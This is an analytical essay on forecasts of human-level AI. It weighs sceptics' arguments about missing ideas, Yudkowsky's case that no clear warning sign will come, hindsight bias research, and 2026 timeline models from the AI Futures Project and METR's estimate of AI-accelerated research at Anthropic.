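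Developers have already started to build such combinations. When a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a rule-based proof checker verified every step. Marcus himself says in a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in the programming tool Claude Code. If so, his case against pure LLMs may be correct but have little bearing on when human-level AI arrives, because companies no longer rely on pure LLMs.

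A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions, and so plan. LeCun thinks that scaling won't produce a good one because the physical world is much harder to predict than text. A language model chooses from a limited set of word fragments. A model that predicted the next second of a street video in the same way would have to guess how every leaf will move, which is mostly random and doesn't matter to a driver. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore favour networks that predict a compact summary of the scene, which would include a cyclist's position but leave out the leaves. They present this as a promising direction and say it is an open question which design adapts best.

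The last ability is bodily skill. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system that only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act. Text leaves out the mundane knowledge everyone takes for granted, and more text would not supply it. A passive observer also typically learns which things go together, whereas an agent can intervene to find out what causes what. The chapter nonetheless finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast that household robots would remain "all demo and very little product" that year.

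These gaps matter to different degrees. Human-level AI, as defined earlier, covers cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as fixing a tap. A seed AI might need even fewer abilities, because it only has to be good at AI research, and LeCun concedes that LLMs are good at the programming and mathematics involved. The lack of continual learning and of reliability in unfamiliar situations is most likely to delay a seed AI, because research often involves unfamiliar situations.

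### From a missing idea to decades

Even if scaling can't produce one of these abilities, researchers could still find the missing idea next year. The conclusion that human-level AI is decades away needs premises about how many ideas are missing, how often researchers find ideas of that size, and whether they must find them in order.

A simple model shows how much depends on these premises. It assumes that a missing idea has the same chance of arriving every year, however long people have already looked for it, and that the average wait is ten years.

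| What is missing | Average wait | Chance of having everything within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 10 years | 86% |
| Five ideas, each needing the one before | 50 years | 5% |
| Five ideas, which different groups pursue at once | 23 years | 48% |
| Five ideas in order, arriving twice as fast | 25 years | 37% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but people who agree that five ideas are missing could reasonably hold any of the last three positions.

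In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to identify 23 constraints on general intelligence. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's words connect to things in the world and not just to other words. Bakshi argues that the constraints belong to different levels of description and that none reduces to another, much as the laws of economics do not reduce to those of physics. Progress on one therefore does not guarantee progress on the rest, and Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance nor scaling alone can produce AGI.

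But two things can need separate explanations and still have a common cause. Economics may not reduce to neuroscience, yet a child with an ordinary brain and upbringing learns both to catch a ball and to bargain over sweets. Similarly, training on text gave models grammar, translation and some reasoning, which linguists and logicians study separately. So whether 23 constraints require 23 inventions is an empirical question. Bakshi accepts that some may reduce to others, or be met by designs already under development, and examines only six in depth.

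The rate at which ideas arrive is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on what counts as an idea. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, became widely known in 1986, and the transformer, the design behind present LLMs, appeared in 2017. Counting only advances of that size gives roughly one in thirty years. Including attention mechanisms (2014) and residual connections (2015), both of which the transformer uses, raises the rate to several in a decade.

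Chollet's complaint about OpenAI offers a reason to expect slow progress, since few people will look for other approaches if nearly everyone works on LLMs. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that this concentration narrows the search, but they find it understandable because shared tools and tests create momentum. If concentration caused the delay, though, the delay should shrink as more researchers try other approaches. LeCun now runs a company devoted to world models, and Marcus predicted that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would escalate in 2026. He expected his own forecasts to do less well than before because the field had become more open-minded.

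The dates these critics give or cite are also closer than "decades" suggests. Marcus firmly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in October 2025 he quoted with approval the view of Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that it was a decade away. Chollet's remark implies that AGI was near enough for a delay of five to ten years to matter. A seed AI in 2035 would be later than Silicon Valley expects, but well within the lifetimes of most people now living.

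### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

People who hold this view often cite a survey in the AAAI report of March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AAAI also surveyed its wider community, receiving 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

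Most attention went to the finding that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, considered the vast investments in scaling misplaced. Marcus's remedy received some support in a separate set of AAAI questions on reasoning, where 61.8% of respondents put the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning at half or more.

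The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. According to the report, the people who answered on embodied AI were self-selected. The survey also predates the models of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

A more basic difficulty is that the statement concerns only the scaling up of current approaches. It covers all of them, although The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as one about language models. A researcher who expects one more breakthrough next year and AGI the year after should answer "very unlikely", and so should one who expects AGI in 2150. The survey therefore records widespread doubt about a method, which can imply a date only when combined with the premises about missing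 ideas.

Surveys that ask for dates get less discouraging answers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the large survey by Katja Grace and her collaborators. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. The AAAI survey had different respondents, so the two results can't be combined directly. But a typical researcher could, without contradiction, doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect human-level AI by mid-century.

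### Doubts about economic change

The view that human-level AI is far off is different from the view that AI will change the economy slowly, though the two are easy to confuse. Somebody might expect human-level AI in 2028 and still think that hospitals, courts and building firms will take decades to reorganise around it. That person does not dispute that a seed AI can be built soon. In the survey by Grace and her collaborators, the median date for the full automation of labour, which depends on deployment as well as ability, was 2116, 69 years after the date for human-level machines.

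Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about AI, considers what a responsible sceptic can say against three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that such systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that these predictions are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven, and its effects more gradual.

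Williams also says that a responsible sceptic does not confidently predict that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is about to "hit a wall". Bouchard's claim that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six problems is hard to reconcile with that standard. The more cautious claim, that present methods may need new ideas and nobody can predict when they will come, easily meets it. But anyone who makes only this claim has to allow that the ideas could come soon, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

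## The view that nobody can yet tell how hard it is

Some people think nobody knows how much work it will take to fill the gaps in present AI, so they don't use those gaps to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this view in a 2017 essay, replying to researchers who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and preferred to wait for a sign that it was near. He predicted that no sign short of AGI itself would be clear enough to settle whether it was near.

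Yudkowsky compared the sign people were waiting for to a fire alarm. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. By Yudkowsky's account, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But people leave when they hear an alarm because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they don't risk looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but no signal that would let people act on it without that risk.

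### Why it is hard to know that AGI is decades away

Yudkowsky thinks that researchers who say AGI is fifty years off usually mean that they can't see how to build it. People who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, just as someone waiting to roll a six expects the same wait before every roll. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi were pessimistic about their own inventions a few years before they succeeded. Yudkowsky does not claim that such forecasts are always wrong. Some people who thought flight was decades away were right, but they had the same grounds as those who were wrong.

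Progress also depends on the best-informed people in a field, but most opinions about it come from people with average knowledge. Suppose a technology needs ten ideas, and the leading group has nine but published only six. An outsider who has read everything published will think four ideas are missing when the group needs just one.

Yudkowsky's own example of Fermi shows a limit to this argument. Yudkowsky says that three months before Fermi finished a nuclear reactor, he no longer thought one was far off, because he could see how to build it. So the people working on a technology may be able to tell how hard it is before outsiders can.

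Yudkowsky next argues that frontier research always feels hard, even as tools improve, because researchers there work on things that are barely possible. Splitting atoms felt hard in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine". Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week the most that the whole research community had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. An informal poll is weak evidence, but few people in the field would dispute that its tools improve quickly. The difficulty of researchers' present work is therefore a poor guide to how hard AGI will be.

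The argument from tools cannot show that AGI is close, though, because it applies to tasks that somebody can already do with great effort, and nobody can yet build AGI.

The last step is the most important. To know that AGI is decades away, somebody would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to get, and Yudkowsky thinks people rarely know this until they have almost all the pieces. The lists of missing abilities in the previous section don't provide this knowledge. "Continual learning", for example, describes what a finished system would do but not the idea that would make it work, so it doesn't help anyone estimate how long that idea will take to find.

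Chollet was more confident in the essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, writing that superhuman AI would be the work of countless people over "timescales we can barely comprehend". Yudkowsky's general objection to such arguments was that showing that some amount of a thing is necessary does not show that a large amount is. He was discussing how much experience a machine needs to learn, but the objection also applies to inferring that AGI is far off because some ideas are missing.

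Yudkowsky also cited an early survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and her collaborators. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, chosen at random, gave a figure of 121 years for machines being able to fully automate all occupations. The two questions are close to equivalent, so Yudkowsky concluded that the respondents had no real estimate and were saying what sounded respectable.

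A more charitable explanation is that the surveyors first asked the second group when several particular jobs would be automated, and people who have just placed one job forty years away may feel they should put "all occupations" well beyond it. But if the order of the questions can shift answers by decades, those answers are poor evidence that anyone knows the date.

### Apparent and intrinsic difficulty

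The word "hard" can refer to two quantities. The apparent difficulty of a problem is how hard it looks to people with today's knowledge and tools. Its intrinsic difficulty is how much work it takes by the best route, whether or not anyone knows it. The objection depends on the intrinsic difficulty being high, but people can observe only the apparent difficulty.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a 2008 essay later included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He recalled a man telling him, about intelligence, "Understanding the problem is too hard. You'll never do it." Yudkowsky argued that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about a person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon, and that people who don't understand intelligence tend to mistake their ignorance for a discovery that it is intractable.

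His historical example is alchemy. Alchemists memorised long lists of things that acids do, and most of them probably thought their work was simply difficult. They didn't know they lacked the idea of atoms and molecules. Once chemists had that idea, much of the work became easier.

*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the same point with a parable about people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators contain huge tables of facts that experts have typed in, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", and fail on any sum outside the tables. The leading experts think it will take at least a century to build a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old. One bystander concludes that arithmetic is "just too hard for humans to solve", although a short set of rules for carrying digits would solve it.

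The same essay gives a real example of a problem that looked hard because an idea was missing. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if the owner then hears that there was a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Ordinary logic cannot represent this, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. AI researchers invented dozens of "non-monotonic" logics in which one could, and had to keep patching them.

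The computer scientist Judea Pearl solved the problem with graphical models, which are diagrams of what causes what, with probabilities attached. Suppose that burglars come on one night in 1,000 and small earthquakes on one night in 10,000, and that either always sets off the alarm. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglar is about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%

If the owner learns that there was an earthquake, that explains the alarm, and the probability of a burglar drops back to 0.1%. This drop follows from the arithmetic, so nobody has to write a rule for withdrawing the conclusion. The diagram also keeps the arithmetic manageable. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion entries, but if each fact has at most two direct causes, 120 numbers are enough.

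Yudkowsky drew the stronger lesson from such cases that clever ways of getting around one's ignorance don't work. Later developments count against this. One of the confused proposals in his parable is a machine that learns arithmetic by reading the web. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 forum post, points out that developers later built language models in roughly that way. According to the post, Yudkowsky assumed that intelligence has a simple core, as arithmetic does. If intelligence is instead a bundle of many abilities, learning language first may be the easier route.

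Some commenters defended him by arguing that his subject was understanding, and that a language model that can add doesn't explain addition. But he also wrote "Until you know your idea will work, it won't", which is a prediction about results. A reader of MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2012) had already objected that machine learning routinely produces things that work even though nobody understands them.

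The mistake weakens Yudkowsky's account of how AI would arrive, but it supports his more modest claim about difficulty, because he misjudged which approaches could work even after thinking about the problem for years.

### Problems that are easy and problems that only look easy afterwards

People who make the usual reply often add that the problem may look easy in hindsight. That could be because it was easy all along and only a missing idea made it look hard, as with the burglar alarm, or because it was hard and people who know the solution no longer see how hard it was.

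Finding a ship's longitude was hard in this way. Nearly all the difficulty lay in making an accurate clock, although the idea of using one now sounds obvious. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator with a clock set to the time at home can compare it with local noon and work out how far east or west the ship has gone. Gemma Frisius published this idea in 1530. But a clock that is four minutes wrong gives a longitude that is wrong by one degree, which is 60 nautical miles at the equator, and no clock of the time could stay accurate through weeks of rolling, damp and changing temperatures. John Harrison finished one that could in 1759, after about thirty years of work.

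Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in three experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, students in Israel read descriptions, each about 150 words long, of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other four groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false.

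The average estimates for the war, among English-speaking students, were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who had no report of the outcome | Estimate by students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

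Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with four events, which gave 24 comparisons. Telling people that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale, and knowing the result changed which facts seemed relevant. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who believed the British had won gave a rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those given no report of the result gave it 4.28.

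In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly better than when nobody had asked them to ignore it. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't.

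Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, but two later attempts failed. The evidence for hindsight bias, however, goes well beyond Fischhoff's original design. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review article, counts more than 800 papers that feature it and reports that it occurs around the world and in both young and old people.

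Fischhoff measured how probable people thought an outcome was, so applying his results to inventions requires assuming that judgments of difficulty are affected similarly. The relevance ratings make this plausible, because much of an inventor's work is finding out which facts matter, and anyone who learns the solution learns that without doing the work.

Hindsight bias gives no reason to think that human-level AI is easier than it looks. Even if people will one day call a hard problem obvious, somebody has to do the hard work of solving it first. Only the missing-idea case offers a shortcut. The bias should also make people suspicious of lists of problems that "turned out to be easy", since the people who compile them already know the answers.

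It does support a different point of Yudkowsky's, that readers of history can see which signs mattered before the first aeroplane or the first reactor and so imagine that contemporaries could see them too. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that hindsight bias could in the extreme make the past look free of surprises and leave people facing a future full of them.

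### What ignorance allows

If apparent difficulty is a poor guide to intrinsic difficulty, a problem may be harder than it looks as well as easier. Yudkowsky's example of the alchemists shows both. The chemistry they lacked later made much of their work easier, but it also showed that what many of them wanted most, turning lead into gold, was harder than they had thought, because no chemical process can do it.

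The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in a comment on "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and people can master them only by mastering the details. He thought anyone hoping for powerful insights should ask how often they come and how many AI needs, and he did not find the record encouraging. Elsewhere in his debate with Yudkowsky, he used the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had many of the key ideas decades early, but his team did not become radically more productive. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements by a large community.

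Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. He was right to separate the two, but doing so makes the usual reply less reassuring. A problem's intrinsic difficulty doesn't include the time people spend looking for the idea that solves it, so a problem that is easy for anyone who has the idea can still go unsolved for generations. For example, the laws of probability that Pearl used were about two centuries old when his book on graphical models appeared in 1988.

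Not knowing when AGI will arrive is different from expecting it soon, as Yudkowsky says. He thinks the best forecasters of past inventions probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both a day before the invention and decades before it. His argument against confident forecasts applies equally to someone who is sure that AGI will arrive next year.

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of AI and thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, replied that his point about hidden progress was true but not probabilistic enough. A laboratory could be close to AGI without outsiders knowing, but if people look for signs of this and find none, that is still weak evidence that no laboratory is close.

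Yudkowsky and Constantin disagree about whether a lack of clear signs is evidence that AGI isn't close. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AGI within five years, and thinks outsiders would have a 50% chance of seeing clear signs if it were that close and a 10% chance if it weren't. Seeing no clear signs should then lower the 20% to about 12%. If outsiders are equally likely to see such signs in both cases, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, the estimate should stay at 20%. Constantin's position seems safer, because it requires only that an approaching AGI makes signs slightly more likely. The adjustment may be small, though, and seeing clear signs should raise the estimate.

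The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky's main conclusion and agreed that most talk about when AGI will arrive is not based on models of progress in AI. But he thought it unfair to expect experts to name on the spot something AI would not be able to do within two years, and he did not take their hesitation as strong evidence that they had no model. He also questioned whether long-range forecasts have to be based on short-range ones. Someone who thinks that problems in AI get exponentially harder, or that machine learning will master many tasks without ever leading to general intelligence, could be surprised by next year's results and still have a reasoned view about the next forty years. One of his readers pointed out that climate scientists can forecast long-term trends without being able to forecast the weather.

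This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can know anything about the date. But anyone who uses a model of this kind has to specify which results would count against it. If an AI's failure at a task would make them more confident that AGI is far off, a success should make them less confident. They are no longer testing the model if they explain every success by saying that the task was easier than it looked.

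Mowshowitz also gave a reason to discount what experts say in public. Experts who predict AGI soon look foolish if they are wrong and get little credit if they are right, he argued, so "decades" is the safe answer whatever they believe. He added that decades is not very long, and that knowing reliably that AGI was forty years away would itself be quite an alarm.

### The signs by late 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that the signs would stay open to dispute until the end, and that after each breakthrough people would still not know how many more were necessary. He expected late sceptics to point out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and the dispute continues, as he predicted. But smart-seeming conversation came earlier in AI's development than he expected, since he had treated an AI capable of it as already an AGI. Chatbots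 have seemed smart to many people since 2022, but most of those people don't think they were talking to a human-level AI.

He also explained why impressive results are so easy to dispute. People are unsure how much general intelligence each task requires, and machines will tend to master first the tasks whose requirements people most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly showed that a machine could play superb chess without much general ability. A sceptic can say the same about present AI's successes in mathematics and programming, which LeCun puts down to how predictable the sequences in those fields are. This explanation becomes weaker as machines master more tasks, because it is harder to maintain that the few remaining tasks are the ones that need intelligence.

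Other parts of the prediction have been less accurate. Yudkowsky expected the date to remain about as unclear as it was in 2017, but estimates have changed a lot. The early survey's figure of 44 years implied a date of about 2060, a later edition gave 2047, and by 2025 even Marcus was quoting "a decade" with approval. Yudkowsky also thought that heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction when AGI was almost complete. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement made the worry much more respectable, though it was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, since many researchers rejected it.

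Until human-level AI arrives, nobody can test the claim that the signs of its approach will stay disputable to the end. If the claim is true, disagreement among experts is no evidence that human-level AI is far away, because experts in 2026 would disagree both if it were two years away and if it were thirty.

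## The view that it is close because AI now does part of the research

The objection's third premise is about what a human team can do. The people who expect human-level AI soonest think this wording is out of date, because AI systems now write code, run experiments and check results at the companies that build them. They think each new model makes these teams of people and AI better at building the next one.

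On this view, human-level AI can be hard to build and still be close, because AI speeds up the research. Suppose it would take thirty more years at the 2024 pace of research. At twice that pace, it would take fifteen. If the pace starts at twice the 2024 level and then doubles every year, the same work takes about three and a half years. Someone can therefore agree with the critics that an enormous amount of work remains and still expect it to be finished by about 2030. For that to happen, AI must already speed up AI research a good deal, and the speed-up must keep growing.

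The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has developed this view in the most detail. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the full automation of coding leads during 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### How the AI Futures Project forecasts

The group's model starts from a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the methods. A company that trains with three times the computation, using methods that are twice as efficient, has six times the effective compute. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and then when a company will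 have that much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the requirement from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue.

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives each model a large set of tasks that people have also done and fits a curve of roughly this form:

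P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Using a new set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set.

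The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change them by a factor of 2.3, though that is only about five months of progress at the current rate of doubling.

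The meaning of a doubling is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models are well past that range, but a trend line that includes models still within it may exaggerate how fast those models were improving.

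A forecaster who uses time horizons to predict a date also has to decide what horizon an Automated Coder would have, and nobody knows. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, cut his median estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland and colleagues admit it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

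They prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If programmers with AI work u times as fast as they would without it, the extra speed is u − 1. Assume that this quantity doubles every D months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of U. Then

months to wait = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

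The present speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of a factor of 2 is a judgment. It lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study and the average answer of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff who use AI all day may well overrate it. Yet the forecast depends less on this number than one might expect. A present speed-up of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move the date to the spring of 2030. Keeping his estimate of 2 but making the doubling time twice as long would have the same effect. The method does require the assumption that growth stays exponential through at least four more doublings.

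Revenue is a cruder measure of how much useful work AI does. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker support than it would be if the methods used unrelated evidence, since all three track the same few companies and largely the same coding products.

In the model, once coding is automated, companies run more experiments, find better methods and train more capable AI, which then automates more of the research. Writing code is only part of research, so the model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Such a system would be a seed AI. A later milestone,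 AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, goes somewhat beyond human-level AI as defined earlier.

### The forecasts of 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. At 65% of the predicted pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 allowing for slower growth in computation and staff. By July, further data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the prediction.

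In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecast dates forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought.

| 2026 | What was new | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Progress at 65% of the pace of *AI 2027* | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
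| April | Faster growth in time horizons | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Estimates from coding speed-up and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians are very uncertain. In August Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Two people who built the same model and looked at the same data also disagreed by more than two years.

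The disagreement narrowed sharply on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected these advances soonest, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

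The largest single reason was METR's estimate, published five days before, of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They tried several ways of working out what it implied:

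| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the existing model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The results are close together, but they all rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data or staff accounts, so an error in one of these sources would affect several rows. The earliest date also depends on treating 1.7 as a known fact. If a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and a rough measurement then suggests that result, measurement error may explain part of the discrepancy. A forecaster with any confidence in the August model would therefore settle on a figure somewhat below 1.7. Lifland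 and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data and interview staff. According to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied training computation, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and spoke to roughly 15 employees.

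Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

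METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. If they had started from 1.4, the same guess would have given a factor of only 1.3, which is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year.

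Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the removed parts include the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. The public can see some evidence that progress sped up, but must rely on METR's judgment about the cause.

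Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of a new training method a year after OpenAI did, which would explain the public data about as well. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) suggested this after METR's assessment appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025.

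The research group Epoch AI had independently found that several measures of AI ability accelerated around the release of reasoning models in 2024, which supports the first half of this account. METR's own view that other causes mattered more in late 2025 is compatible with the second half. A new training method should raise the pace of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. A year of data from one company is not enough to distinguish a single increase from the start of a continuing one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a mixture of the two patterns, with one jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the points quite well.

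If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works backwards from the overall pace:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training computation. If AI improves only the methods, they must advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. For example, if methods normally supply half the growth, they have to triple, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain, she widens the range to 2 to 3.
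2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need a further speed-up just to keep going at the new pace. She puts the total at perhaps 10 times.

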